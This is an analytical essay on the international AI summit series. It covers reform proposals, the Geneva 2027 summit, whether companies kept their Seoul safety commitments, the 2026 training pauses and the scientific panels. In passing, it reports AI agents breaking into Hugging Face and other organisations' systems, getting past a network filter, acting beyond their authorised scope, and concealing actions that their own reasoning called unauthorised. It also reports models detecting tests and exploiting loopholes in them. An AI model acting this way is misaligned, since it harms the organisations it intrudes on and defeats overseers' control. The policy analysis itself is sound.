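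None of this shows that any summit reduced the danger from a frontier model. At most, the meetings gave governments shared information and companies a deadline. Those benefits are worth the cost of a conference, but only if someone checks at each summit whether the promises from the last one were kept.

### How to give the series a memory

Nobody is currently responsible for following up on commitments from one summit to the next. Each host chooses the guests, the agenda and the text, and its team then goes back to other work. This is how the thresholds from Seoul could disappear in Paris without anyone having to explain why.

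*The Future of the AI Summit Series* has 30 authors, including Yoshua Bengio, two Google DeepMind employees and several researchers at Chinese institutions. It proposes to improve the summits without building a large bureaucracy, mainly by dividing each one into two parts called Track 1 and Track 2. (The names don't refer to official and unofficial talks.) A core group of leading AI countries would discuss the governance of advanced AI, and a much larger group would discuss how to use AI in the public interest. The leading companies would belong to the core group, perhaps as observers.

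The previous, current and next hosts would also work together under a shared plan covering several years. A small permanent team would work alongside staff appointed by each host. The table lists these and the other main proposals, with the possible benefits and drawbacks of each.

| Proposal | Likely gain | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate core and broad groups | Severe risks stay on the agenda when the host has other interests | Most countries have less say over rules that affect them |
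| Three successive hosts plan together | A new host inherits unfinished work | Three governments must agree, and a fixed plan can go out of date |
| Small permanent team | Somebody keeps records and follows up promises | Members must pay for it and agree on who directs it |
| Core countries choose the host two years ahead, by vote | More time to prepare | Countries outside the core group cannot host |
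| Technical and ministerial meetings between yearly summits | Faster response to new AI systems | More work for small delegations |

Countries would first quarrel over the criteria for joining the core group. Velasco and colleagues suggest considering a country's AI capabilities, its jurisdiction over frontier developers, its pool of experts and its regulation. The United States and China would qualify under almost any version of these criteria, but Brazil or Kenya might not. Both attended the Bletchley summit, so they would have reason to see exclusion from the core group as a demotion.

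The core group would set the agenda for its own part of the summit, but hosts "retain final authority over their summit's deliverables". A host that found severe risks inconvenient could let the core group meet but leave its conclusions out of the final declaration. The core group should therefore have the right to publish its own text.

Extra meetings have become more important because the gaps between summits keep growing. Seoul came less than seven months after Bletchley, Paris nearly nine months after Seoul, and New Delhi a year after Paris. Geneva will follow 16 months after New Delhi. If the time horizon of AI agents doubles every four to seven months, the UN panel's figure, it would grow about two- to threefold between Bletchley and Seoul, and about five- to sixteenfold between New Delhi and Geneva.

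### Preparations for Geneva, June 2027

In *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025), the Swiss government, the Federal Council, declared its interest in hosting. No formal procedure existed for choosing a host. India, the current host, had the main say, and other countries were also interested. Switzerland therefore co-chaired one of India's working groups and set aside 130,000 francs in its draft budget for the bid, including an exhibition stand in New Delhi. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028. Successive hosts already work together to some extent, but only by custom.

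The Geneva summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 under the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust". PCtipp's *Fabiola Gianotti wird KI-Delegierte des Bunderates für Geneva AI Summit 2027* gives its two themes as AI for innovation and prosperity, and the conditions for trustworthy AI. Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the particle physics laboratory CERN for ten years, is in charge of the preparations. Her experience of running a scientific institution funded by many governments would be useful if the summit series were ever given a permanent team.

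The Swiss Federal Council expects to spend nearly 6 million francs on the 2027 Geneva summit, ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) reports. According to UVEK and EDA, Britain spent about 43 million francs and France about 11 million on their summits. Geneva is cheaper because it already has conference halls and diplomats from most countries. The organisers also want to share costs with AI for Good, a yearly UN event held in Geneva the same week.

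In an earlier draft budget of 4.9 million francs, from December 2025, the organisers set aside 85,000 francs for about five working groups to meet in person once each before the summit, 375,000 for catering and 575,000 for publicity. The comparison is a little unfair because ministries pay their own officials, who do most of the preparatory work. Still, one meeting is very little if the groups are supposed to settle difficult points before the ministers arrive. The draft has no item for work after the summit.

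Sponsors cover part of the summit's cost. Under a rule reported by PCtipp, their money must not influence the summit's direction, official agenda or political results. But the sponsorship brochure offers those who pay at least 250,000 francs a place on a panel in the official programme and two seats at a dinner for executives. They get access that a small campaign group could not afford, though no vote on the declaration.

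### Ministers instead of heads of government

Switzerland is inviting mainly the ministers responsible for AI, along with representatives of the earlier host countries. Inviting heads of government would have added several million francs in security and protocol costs. Albert Rösti, the minister responsible for the summit, also thinks ministers will have more "concrete" discussions, according to cash.ch's *Rösti möchte KI-Gipfel als Rahmen für Debatte in der Schweiz* (2026).

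The Seoul summit gives his argument some support, because ministers there produced a more precise text on severe risks than any of the leaders' meetings did. But it is only one case, and the American government of 2024 was much keener on such a text. Ministers also have less authority than leaders. An official who wanted to accept common testing standards might have to call Washington or Beijing, where other ministries could object. Swiss officials concede that Bletchley and Paris attracted far more attention than Seoul.

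Rösti wants the summit to end in a joint declaration that governments would develop further in the United Arab Emirates in 2028. "I don't want to promise too much," he said, according to Blick (2026), adding that Switzerland did not want to negotiate anything half-finished. Planning to continue the work would be an improvement on the earlier summits, provided that the declaration names tasks and somebody responsible for them, so that the next host is not free to start again.

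Rösti wants as little regulation as possible. He told Blick that too many rules could stifle innovation and keep companies away, and that Switzerland's direct democracy could absorb risks without overregulation. That may be true of risks from how Swiss schools or hospitals use AI, but direct democracy offers little protection against risks from models that foreign companies train, because Swiss voters cannot decide by referendum how those companies build them. Watson's *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* reports that in July he had said it was the UN's task to present a minimal form of governance. He also suggested that the industry certify companies with good practices.

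Officials deliberately left the agenda open for a long time, arguing around the end of 2025 that any topics they chose would probably be out of date within a few months. This was a small example of the pacing problem. Waiting was sensible, but it meant the working groups were not due to start until September 2026, which leaves them nine months to agree on anything difficult.

### The Swiss motion on extreme risks

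In early October 2026, members of all six parliamentary groups in the National Council, the larger chamber of the Swiss parliament, argued that it was not enough for Switzerland to be a good host of the 2027 AI summit in Geneva. They asked for more money and a clear aim for the summit, according to Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen*. They want it to focus on extreme risks and produce results that others can verify, rather than non-binding declarations of intent, according to Swissinfo's *La Suisse doit placer les risques au coeur du sommet sur l'IA*.

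Their motion, which members of the different groups submitted in parallel, would instruct the Federal Council to do the following, according to cash.ch's *Bundesrat nimmt Forderung nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit an*:

- work in Geneva towards internationally agreed minimum standards for the extreme risks of the most capable models, based on what the models can do and the effects they have
- support an international network for common safety standards, independent evaluation and verification
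- strengthen Swiss projects for the technical infrastructure.

The Federal Council is willing to accept the motion but gave no reasons. The National Council votes next. The motion binds the government only if the smaller chamber, the Council of States, also passes it, which could take until the June session, just before the summit. The delay may not matter much, because a government that supports the motion can start acting on it before the votes.

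Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of parliament, wrote in an Inside IT column on 25 November that the government had become more ambitious after some initial hesitation, but he co-sponsored the motion and is not a neutral judge of its success. The government's acceptance also fits with Rösti's wish for minimal regulation, since the motion obliges Switzerland only to work towards minimum standards. Other governments would decide whether that effort succeeds.

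Linda de Ventura, a Social Democrat, and 14 colleagues asked Switzerland's Federal Council to use the Geneva summit to start a process towards a legally binding agreement on severe AI risks. The Council partly shares their concern but opposes the motion, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026). The government therefore wants Switzerland to seek common standards, but not a treaty to enforce them.

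Andrey's preferred model is the Basel Committee, in which banking supervisors agree on standards for large banks. Its rules have no legal force, but members are expected to write them into national law, and most do. Standards can therefore work without a treaty. But banking supervisors already had the power to restrict or close a bank when they began to meet in the 1970s. Geneva lacks that kind of authority, since the American AI institute cannot stop the release of a model.

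The most realistic way to carry out the motion may be to return to the thresholds from Seoul. Switzerland, the United States and 25 other countries have already endorsed identifying them, so the Swiss could ask for the proposals that ministers intended to develop before Paris. A small group could publish those proposals in Geneva as a separate text, open to any government to join later. The Trump administration might refuse because its predecessor signed the Seoul statement, and China never signed it. But to refuse, either would have to turn down a specific proposal in front of the other delegations, which neither had to do in New Delhi.

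## Whether companies kept their promises, and how their leaders act as diplomats

On 21 May 2024, Britain and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which 16 companies promised to set their own thresholds for severe risks. Ministers in Seoul called for such thresholds the next day. No court can enforce the commitments, but they are a good test of whether companies keep voluntary promises, because they came with a deadline and anyone can check whether a company has published a document.

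### What the companies promised in Seoul

According to the copy in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of a database of AI policy documents, each company promised to:

- assess the risks of its frontier models before release and, where appropriate, before and during training
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, and explain how it chose them
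- describe what it will do if a model reaches a threshold
- refuse to develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot keep the risks below the thresholds
- publish a safety framework covering all this by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025.

Nine of the 16 companies were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China. On 7 February 2025, days before the deadline, the American companies Nvidia and Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI joined (MLex, 2025), bringing the total to 20.

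The companies kept a lot of discretion. Each sets its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government, meaning the government of the country where it has its headquarters. It can also withhold information that it judges would increase risk or reveal too many commercial secrets. It should still share such details with trusted actors, but the only governments named in the text are "home governments". Australia therefore had no particular claim to hear from OpenAI about the Medicare breach.

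OpenAI had no written requirement of its own to notify any external body of serious incidents, according to its survey answers in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies on safety. The Index covers evidence up to 3 June 2026, 15 days before OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal.

### How many signatories published a framework

By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, count the other eight, including all three Chinese companies, as having broken their promise.

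The compliance rate depends slightly on what counts as a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies that have published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM has summarised its existing AI governance but not how it would manage severe risks, and Samsung has a framework for AI that runs on its devices. A generous count that included these two would raise compliance from 60% to 70%.

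Two of the missing companies, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), had still not published a framework by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. Its Index does not cover the other six. Mistral has signed the EU's Code of Practice, so the AI Office may have seen a framework that the public has not.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, also signed domestic safety commitments organised by a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. But Zhang and colleagues cite a Concordia AI survey in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results of their risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack skills without publishing the results.

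### What the published frameworks say

A company can meet the Seoul deadline with a document that commits it to very little. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the 12 frameworks, and three of the elements in its comparison closely match the Seoul promises.

| Element | Frameworks with it | Frameworks without it |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
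| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |

Only six of the 20 signatories had put the strongest Seoul promise fully into a published policy, with conditions for halting both development and deployment. They were Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A missing capability threshold is less clearly a breach, because the Seoul text also lets companies base thresholds on other things, such as estimates of risk.

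The frameworks are often weakly worded too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored each of the 12 on 65 criteria taken largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%.

Aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods, so AI companies' low scores are partly a sign of a young industry. But a company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 51%, almost three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where it would score 75% against a median of 20%. For example, most companies name no executive responsible for risk and seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit, though they could fix both without any advance in AI research.

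Companies often use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" when their frameworks cover serious steps like pausing development. They also describe the risks they will not accept as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. This wording makes it hard for an outsider to show that a company has broken a promise. Several frameworks also measure risk relative to competitors' models, so if one company lowers its standards, the others can follow without rewriting their frameworks.

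Stelling and colleagues scored what the documents promise, which is not always what a company does. A company may test its models carefully despite having a thin framework, or ignore a good framework under pressure.

### The study of the White House commitments

Seven companies had made an earlier set of promises to the Biden White House in July 2023. Eight more joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked all 16 companies.

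The eight commitments were too vague to check as written, so the researchers turned them into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the original wording. A promise about research on social risks, for instance, became four questions, including whether the company takes steps to protect children. A company scored a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. The researchers left out press reports and leaks.

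| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average score | 53% |
| Highest score (OpenAI) | 83% |
| Lowest score (Apple) | 13% |
| Average for the security of model weights | 17% |
| Companies scoring zero on the security of model weights | 11 of 16 |

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The 17% is the score that public evidence can support least, so it may be less alarming than it looks. A company with good security has reason not to describe it in detail, and the companies had promised to protect their weights, not to publish how. Some of the 11, such as Salesforce and Palantir, mainly use or sell AI rather than develop frontier models, so the promise didn't suit them well.

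A high score shows only that a company did something that matches its promise, which it might have done anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, already tested their models for dangerous abilities before the White House asked them to. Wang and colleagues propose that companies report, six months after making a commitment, what they have done and especially what they changed because of it.

A promise is easier to check when a government is supposed to receive what was promised. At the Bletchley summit, four leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, almost six months later, three of them had not given Britain's AI institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The British government could see for itself that it lacked access, but had no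 power to require it.

The companies' joint promises in New Delhi in February 2026 were milder. Leading developers and several Indian companies said they would share anonymised data on how people use AI and test their models in more languages. These steps could help poorer countries, but they wouldn't stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

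Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy used "if-then" commitments, which tied certain safeguards to certain dangerous capabilities. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would pause.

The policy had some effect. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had reached a threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction. It released the model with stronger protection against theft and misuse, as the policy required.

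With version 3.0 of the policy in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development when safeguards were inadequate. It explained that one company's restraint achieves little if others carry on. The new version lists measures the whole industry should take, including considering a pause, but Anthropic does not commit to taking them alone. According to Semafor, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

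This has some merit. If a company knows it would not keep a promise, withdrawing it openly is better than breaking it in secret, and Amodei's later plan for pacing AI rests on the same view that companies need to slow down together. But competition was fierce in 2023 too, and a promise to pause regardless of what rivals do matters most when they are close behind. METR's policy director feared a "frog-boiling effect", in which risk rises gradually and no single step seems serious enough to justify stopping.

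The change is also hard to reconcile with the commitments Anthropic signed in Seoul. The Seoul text allows a company to change its approach if it publicly explains why, which Anthropic did. But refusing to develop or deploy a model with intolerable risks was itself one of the commitments, not just a way of meeting them. No institution is responsible for deciding whether Anthropic is in breach.

The Future of Life Institute finds that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or withdrawn promises to pause unilaterally. Frequent changes make all of these policies harder to follow. METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions of Anthropic's policy from September 2023 to May 2025, and five more since February 2026. Some revisions are sensible, because nobody in 2023 knew exactly which tests would be useful in 2026. But unless companies list their changes and explain them,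 outsiders can't easily tell whether a revision corrects a policy or weakens it.

Laws that refer to these frameworks are of limited help, because a company can reduce its exposure to fines by promising less. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, and New York's RAISE Act allows up to $3 million for repeated violations. These laws may therefore encourage the vague language that Stelling and colleagues criticise. An outside minimum standard, like the one in the EU's Code, would limit how little a company could promise.

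### The pauses of 2026

Six months after Anthropic gave up its pledge, Anthropic and OpenAI both began pausing some of their work. OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra*, a post about its GPT-6 Astra model, and Anthropic described its own in a post on 31 August.

| Company | What happened before | What the company stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its agents attacked Hugging Face in July | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
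| OpenAI | The same attack | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | It found that Claude models had entered three organisations' systems | Cybersecurity tests with outside partners, and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | An agent got around a network filter during training on 20 September | Other training, testing and use with software tools, for its most capable models | Until it was confident in new safeguards |
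| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests | The public release planned for October | No new date given |

(In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training process rewards successful attempts, which is how agents acquire much of their skill.)

Accounts of the September pause differ. The Press Trust of India reported OpenAI's explanation that an agent had got past the filter and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause to summer incidents in which agents probed American government websites.

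These pauses suggest that the companies will sometimes give up time in a race. Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost OpenAI sales, and no law required it. The companies also did more than their public positions suggested they would. In the spring, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if several companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could check. The Future of Life Institute notes that neither company offered to go first or defined what would start or end a pause.

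But most of the pauses came after an agent had escaped. The Seoul commitments and Anthropic's old policy were supposed to stop work before that point. The companies also chose what to stop and when to start again, and OpenAI had no outside team with the access METR later received at Anthropic to confirm that the problem was solved. OpenAI resumed its largest run on 28 August, and another agent escaped 23 days later. The cause may have been different, so this doesn't prove the August pause was too short, but it is a reason not to leave the decision to restart entirely to the company.

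### Altman and Amodei at the Security Council

On 23 September 2026, after the agent's latest escape and before the news of the latest pause, Altman and Amodei told the UN Security Council in a briefing that AI could be a risk to all, the Associated Press reported. Both had recently said what they wanted from governments. OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September, and Amodei had published his pacing plan on 12 September.

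The Security Council can adopt decisions that bind every UN member, which no AI summit can do. But the United States and China each have a veto, and the Trump administration opposes global regulation of AI, so a binding decision was never likely. The following week's agreements were made outside the Council. The United States and China announced their incident channel, and on 29 September, within six days of Altman and Amodei's warning to the Council, the two men's companies signed the White House Accord, which nobody can enforce.

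The briefing may still have been useful, because many of the Council's members have no frontier AI company and their diplomats rarely get to question the people who build these systems. Jack Clark of Anthropic and the Chinese scientist Zeng Yi had addressed the Council at an earlier briefing in July 2023. Clark said then that governments could not leave AI development to companies alone.

A diplomat speaks for a government and follows its instructions. A chief executive can change position as the company's interests or his own views change. Altman is the clearest example:

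- In 2023, he urged the US Senate to require licences and outside audits for powerful AI.
- In 2025, he told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership.
- In February 2026, he said in New Delhi that "we probably need superintelligence to figure out new governance mechanisms".
- In September 2026, he backed a slower pace and his company asked for mandatory rules.

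Some of these changes may be honest responses to events, and the attack on Hugging Face was a good reason for anyone to reconsider. But a government that based its policy on Altman's advice one year would have had to rewrite it the next.

Two chief executives do not represent the whole industry. Google's Sundar Pichai said around the Paris summit that the biggest risk could be "missing out". Arthur Mensch of Mistral calls warnings about extreme risks "distraction tactics" and believes some large companies use such warnings to get rules that shut out smaller competitors. Among the chief executives of the nine graded companies, only Z.ai's Peng Zhang signed the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence. Z.ai still has not published a framework.

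Company leaders also travel with governments to make sales. Altman, Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang joined President Trump at an investment forum in Riyadh in May 2025. Later that month, OpenAI, Nvidia and others announced a large data centre project in Abu Dhabi with G42. The trip produced a firm result much faster than any AI summit has, because each side wanted something the other could deliver. Safety agreements are much harder to arrange during a state visit because they require companies and governments to give something up.

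### What the companies lobbied for

Companies often ask legislators for more specific things than their leaders ask for on stage. The Future of Life Institute compiled the companies' positions on the main AI laws.

| Law | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | None listed | Sought lighter duties for general-purpose models | Opposed classing general-purpose models as high-risk | Sought lighter duties and open-source exemptions |
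| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Objected, then gave cautious support | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed |
| California SB 53 | Supported | No public position | Industry group opposed | No public position |
| New York RAISE Act | None listed | None listed | Industry groups opposed | Industry groups opposed |
| Illinois SB 315 | Supported | Supported | Industry group opposed | Industry group opposed |

Companies don't necessarily agree with everything their industry groups say, but they help fund these groups and can avoid the blame for unpopular positions. A company that takes no public position on a bill is not always neutral. OpenAI took none on SB 53, but it wrote to California's governor to argue against adding state rules on top of federal and international ones.

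OpenAI has changed its position the most. In 2024, it opposed SB 1047 partly because the bill required outside evaluation and incident reporting. Two years later, it supported the Illinois law, which requires outside audits. It has also said it would accept mandatory incident reporting in Australia. The company may have changed its mind, or it may now prefer a few similar state laws to a new fight in each state. In 2025, it supported a federal law to override state rules, while Anthropic opposed one.

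Two groups of donors with ties to frontier AI companies are competing to shape the rules for frontier AI, and both can outspend most civil society groups. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman helped to found Leading the Future, a political group that has raised more than $125 million and campaigns against "burdensome regulation", including safety tests before release. OpenAI says it does not directly fund any such group. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which plans to support 30 to 50 candidates who favour AI safeguards.

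It is hard to say how much all this achieved. The EU imposed duties on general-purpose models despite the lobbying in 2023. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, as the companies wanted, but he had also heard from many other opponents. The laws that passed in California and New York rely mainly on safety frameworks, which the leading companies had already written, so Anthropic gives up little by supporting such a law. This partly fits Mensch's suspicion, though SB 53 does little to shut out small competitors because of its revenue limit.

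The Future of Life Institute campaigns for strict AI rules, and its Index gives companies credit for endorsing a statement against superintelligence that the institute organised. The Index's grades, which come from a panel of seven experts, are therefore open to dispute. Its account of who opposed which law is easier to trust because it cites public letters, press reports and the companies' own statements.

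### What companies should be asked to do in international talks

Without companies in the talks, governments would lack facts they can't get elsewhere. No ministry could have known, for example, that GPT-6.1 Astra was acting outside its instructions in internal tests. A treaty drafted without people who understand how companies train and test models could easily require something impossible or ban something harmless.

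None of this requires giving companies a say over the final text. A parliamentary committee can question a drug company about side effects without letting it decide how many are acceptable. In Seoul, the companies supplied the evidence, set the thresholds and judged whether they had met them, and nobody else had a defined role in checking. It would be better if companies had to answer technical questions, governments decided which risks are acceptable, and evaluators not chosen by the companies checked the results.

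Wang and colleagues suggest three improvements that fit this division. Commitments should state exactly what counts as keeping them, apply only to companies that can carry them out, and let the public check whether they are kept. Before the Geneva summit, the host could ask each company which Seoul promises it has kept, what it has changed since, and why. The host could also ask company speakers to disclose their company's lobbying on related laws, so delegates can compare the speeches with the company's letters to legislators.

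Companies might refuse to attend on those terms, and a host that wants famous guests will be reluctant to risk it. But this threat is weaker than it looks, because the leading companies need access to markets and electricity that governments control. Companies that have kept their promises also have some reason to accept, since they gain little from a system in which Mistral and Inflection AI can sign the same text, publish nothing and still appear on the same list.

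## What scientists contribute to international talks

Companies know the most about their own models, but they stand to gain or lose from how governments use that knowledge. Scientists can give governments a second opinion. Some summarise research in reports, some meet colleagues from rival countries in unofficial dialogues, and some test models for state institutes. Scientists can't make governments act, so their influence depends on what governments sign, fund or stop after hearing them.

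### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

At Bletchley, governments asked for a shared scientific account of what general-purpose AI can do and its risks. Scientists published an interim version before the Seoul summit, a first full report in January 2025 and a second in February 2026. The British government commissioned the report, and its AI Security Institute provides the secretariat, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

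More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate experts to an advisory panel. They include China, India, Brazil, Kenya, Saudi Arabia and the EU. A separate team of over 30 writers, led by Yoshua Bengio, produces the text in three steps:

1. Outside specialists comment on early drafts in their own fields.
2. The team sends a combined draft to the national nominees, a group of senior scientists, and reviewers from companies and civil society.
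3. The writers decide which comments to accept.

The experts whom governments nominate to the panel give only technical feedback, so a government that dislikes a finding can argue against it but can't remove it. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations because they see their task as giving policymakers the evidence. Leaving out recommendations also makes it easier for governments with opposing policies to nominate experts to the same panel, since none of them has to endorse a policy.

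Even so, the United States did not back the 2026 edition, though the 2025 edition had named its Commerce Department. Bengio said American officials commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. The department did not explain why, so its objection may have been to the findings or to international cooperation in general. The writers didn't need American consent to publish, but the country with most of the leading developers no longer backs the shared account of the risks.

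### What the 2026 edition found

Bengio and colleagues found that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. In one competition, an agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

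Testing had also become less reliable. Models more often detected that they were in a test or found loopholes in it, so a developer could miss a dangerous ability before release. Overall employment had not changed, though there were signs of falling demand for early-career workers in some occupations, such as writing.

The team concluded that AI systems were not yet capable enough to cause loss of control, in which they operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. It used evidence from before December 2025. Seven months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. People regained control, so the attack did not disprove the conclusion, but a minister who relied on the February text would have been badly prepared for the attack.

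This is one form of the "evidence dilemma" that the writers describe. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people unprotected if they wait for conclusive data. The writers set out what is known about each risk and where evidence is missing, without telling governments when to act. They also include four OECD scenarios for 2030, ranging from stagnation to much faster progress. A government can use these to look for measures that make sense in every scenario, such as incident reporting.

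Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that the team published two interim updates, in October and November 2025, because it thought the field was moving too fast for one report a year. The first covered new capabilities and their risks. According to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, the second found that the number of companies with risk management frameworks more than doubled in 2025, but that the frameworks' effectiveness was uncertain.

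### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, as El Balad's *مع انطلاق أسبوع الجمعية العامة.. لجنة أممية تحذر من تراجع فاعلية ضوابط* reports. The Secretary-General proposed the 40 members, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay opposed.

The panel's members serve for three years and are independent of governments and companies, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. They come from 37 countries, so many smaller states have a scientist on the panel, but there are few places for people from the United States and China, whose companies develop almost all the leading models.

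The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026, a few days before the UN's Global Dialogue. It covers seven fields, including the economy, security, human rights and child safety. The panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and growing evidence that some already don't. It also found that most countries, including rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

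Co-chair Maria Ressa said the panel included only findings with broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). This makes the findings harder to dismiss. But the panel may have to wait to report a new danger that researchers know from only one or two incidents, even though it warns of evidence arriving too late.

Shorter thematic briefs partly solve this problem. The panel published its first on 21 September, 67 days after Hugging Face announced the breach. OpenAI's agents had noted in their written reasoning that their actions were unauthorised, then carried them out and tried to hide them, according to ABC Color's *El jaqueo de OpenAI a Hugging Face refleja pérdida de control* (2026). Bengio said researchers had long warned about the combination of a goal that people did not intend, the ability to pursue it and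 an environment that allows it, and that all three had now come together in a real system.

The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report overlap, and Bengio helps to lead both. To reduce the duplication, the 2026 Safety Report covers only risks at the frontier and drops subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright. The two bodies could still be a useful check on each other, though they would be a better one if they had different chairs.

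### The climate panel's slower cycle

The usual model for such bodies is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies set up in 1988.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN AI panel | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Emerging risks of the most capable AI | Benefits, risks and effects of AI | Climate science, effects and responses |
| Full reports | Yearly | Yearly | Every five to eight years |
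| Faster products | Interim updates | Thematic briefs | Special reports |
| Role of governments | Nominate reviewers | Appoint members | Nominate authors and approve the summary line by line |
| Policy recommendations | None | None | None |

The IPCC's pace would be too slow for an AI panel. Even at the slower of the two rates the UN panel gives, the time horizon of AI agents would grow more than a thousandfold over the six years of an IPCC assessment. An AI panel working on that schedule would have to start its report again before finishing it.

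Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, which makes it harder for them to dispute the science later in negotiations. No government has approved the AI reports in this way, so a minister can ignore them even after praising them.

Agreement on science doesn't guarantee action. The IPCC's first report came out in 1990, and governments adopted a climate treaty in 1992. But global emissions kept rising for decades because the treaty set no binding limits and cutting emissions was expensive.

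### Did the reports change what governments agreed?

The New Delhi summit is a good test of scientists' influence because the second Safety Report came out about two weeks before it. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote one of the report's forewords, in which he praised dangerous capability thresholds and "if-then" safety commitments as practical approaches. The Indian government had read the evidence and backed it, but its draft declaration left out risk and safety because it was meant to suit both the United States and China.

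Much the same had happened in Paris a year earlier, less than two weeks after the first full report appeared. Lawfare describes a similar change in the G7, where leaders first gave AI safety more attention, then reduced that attention in favour of prosperity. Evidence of risk grew during those years, so a lack of it can't explain the change.

The UN panel published its brief on Hugging Face as leaders arrived in New York for the General Assembly. In his speech there, President Trump said the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. More than 20 countries signed an open letter calling for AI to remain under human control and for UN members to explore a new international institution, according to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #82*. The letter is consistent with the panel's warning, but nothing published shows that one led to the other.

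Scientists had a clearer effect on the EU's Code of Practice than at the summits, because the law required a code and officials asked experts such as Bengio to write it. At the summits, diplomats wrote the text, and scientists supplied background reading for it.

### The scientists' dialogues and their red lines

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading Western and Chinese scientists. Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University convened the first dialogue at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023. Meetings followed in Beijing and Venice in 2024 and in Shanghai in 2025.

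Scientists meeting in Beijing in March 2024 agreed on five "red lines" that no AI system should cross. Ten weeks later, ministers in Seoul named the severe risks that worried them most. Comparing the two texts is the best way to look for the scientists' influence.

| Beijing red line | Nearest wording in the Seoul ministers' statement |
|---|---|
| Copying or improving itself "without explicit human approval and assistance" | Replication and adaptation "without explicit human approval or permission" |
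| Unduly increasing its own power and influence | None |
| Helping people to design weapons of mass destruction | Helping non-state actors with chemical or biological weapons |
| Carrying out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own | None among the named severe risks |
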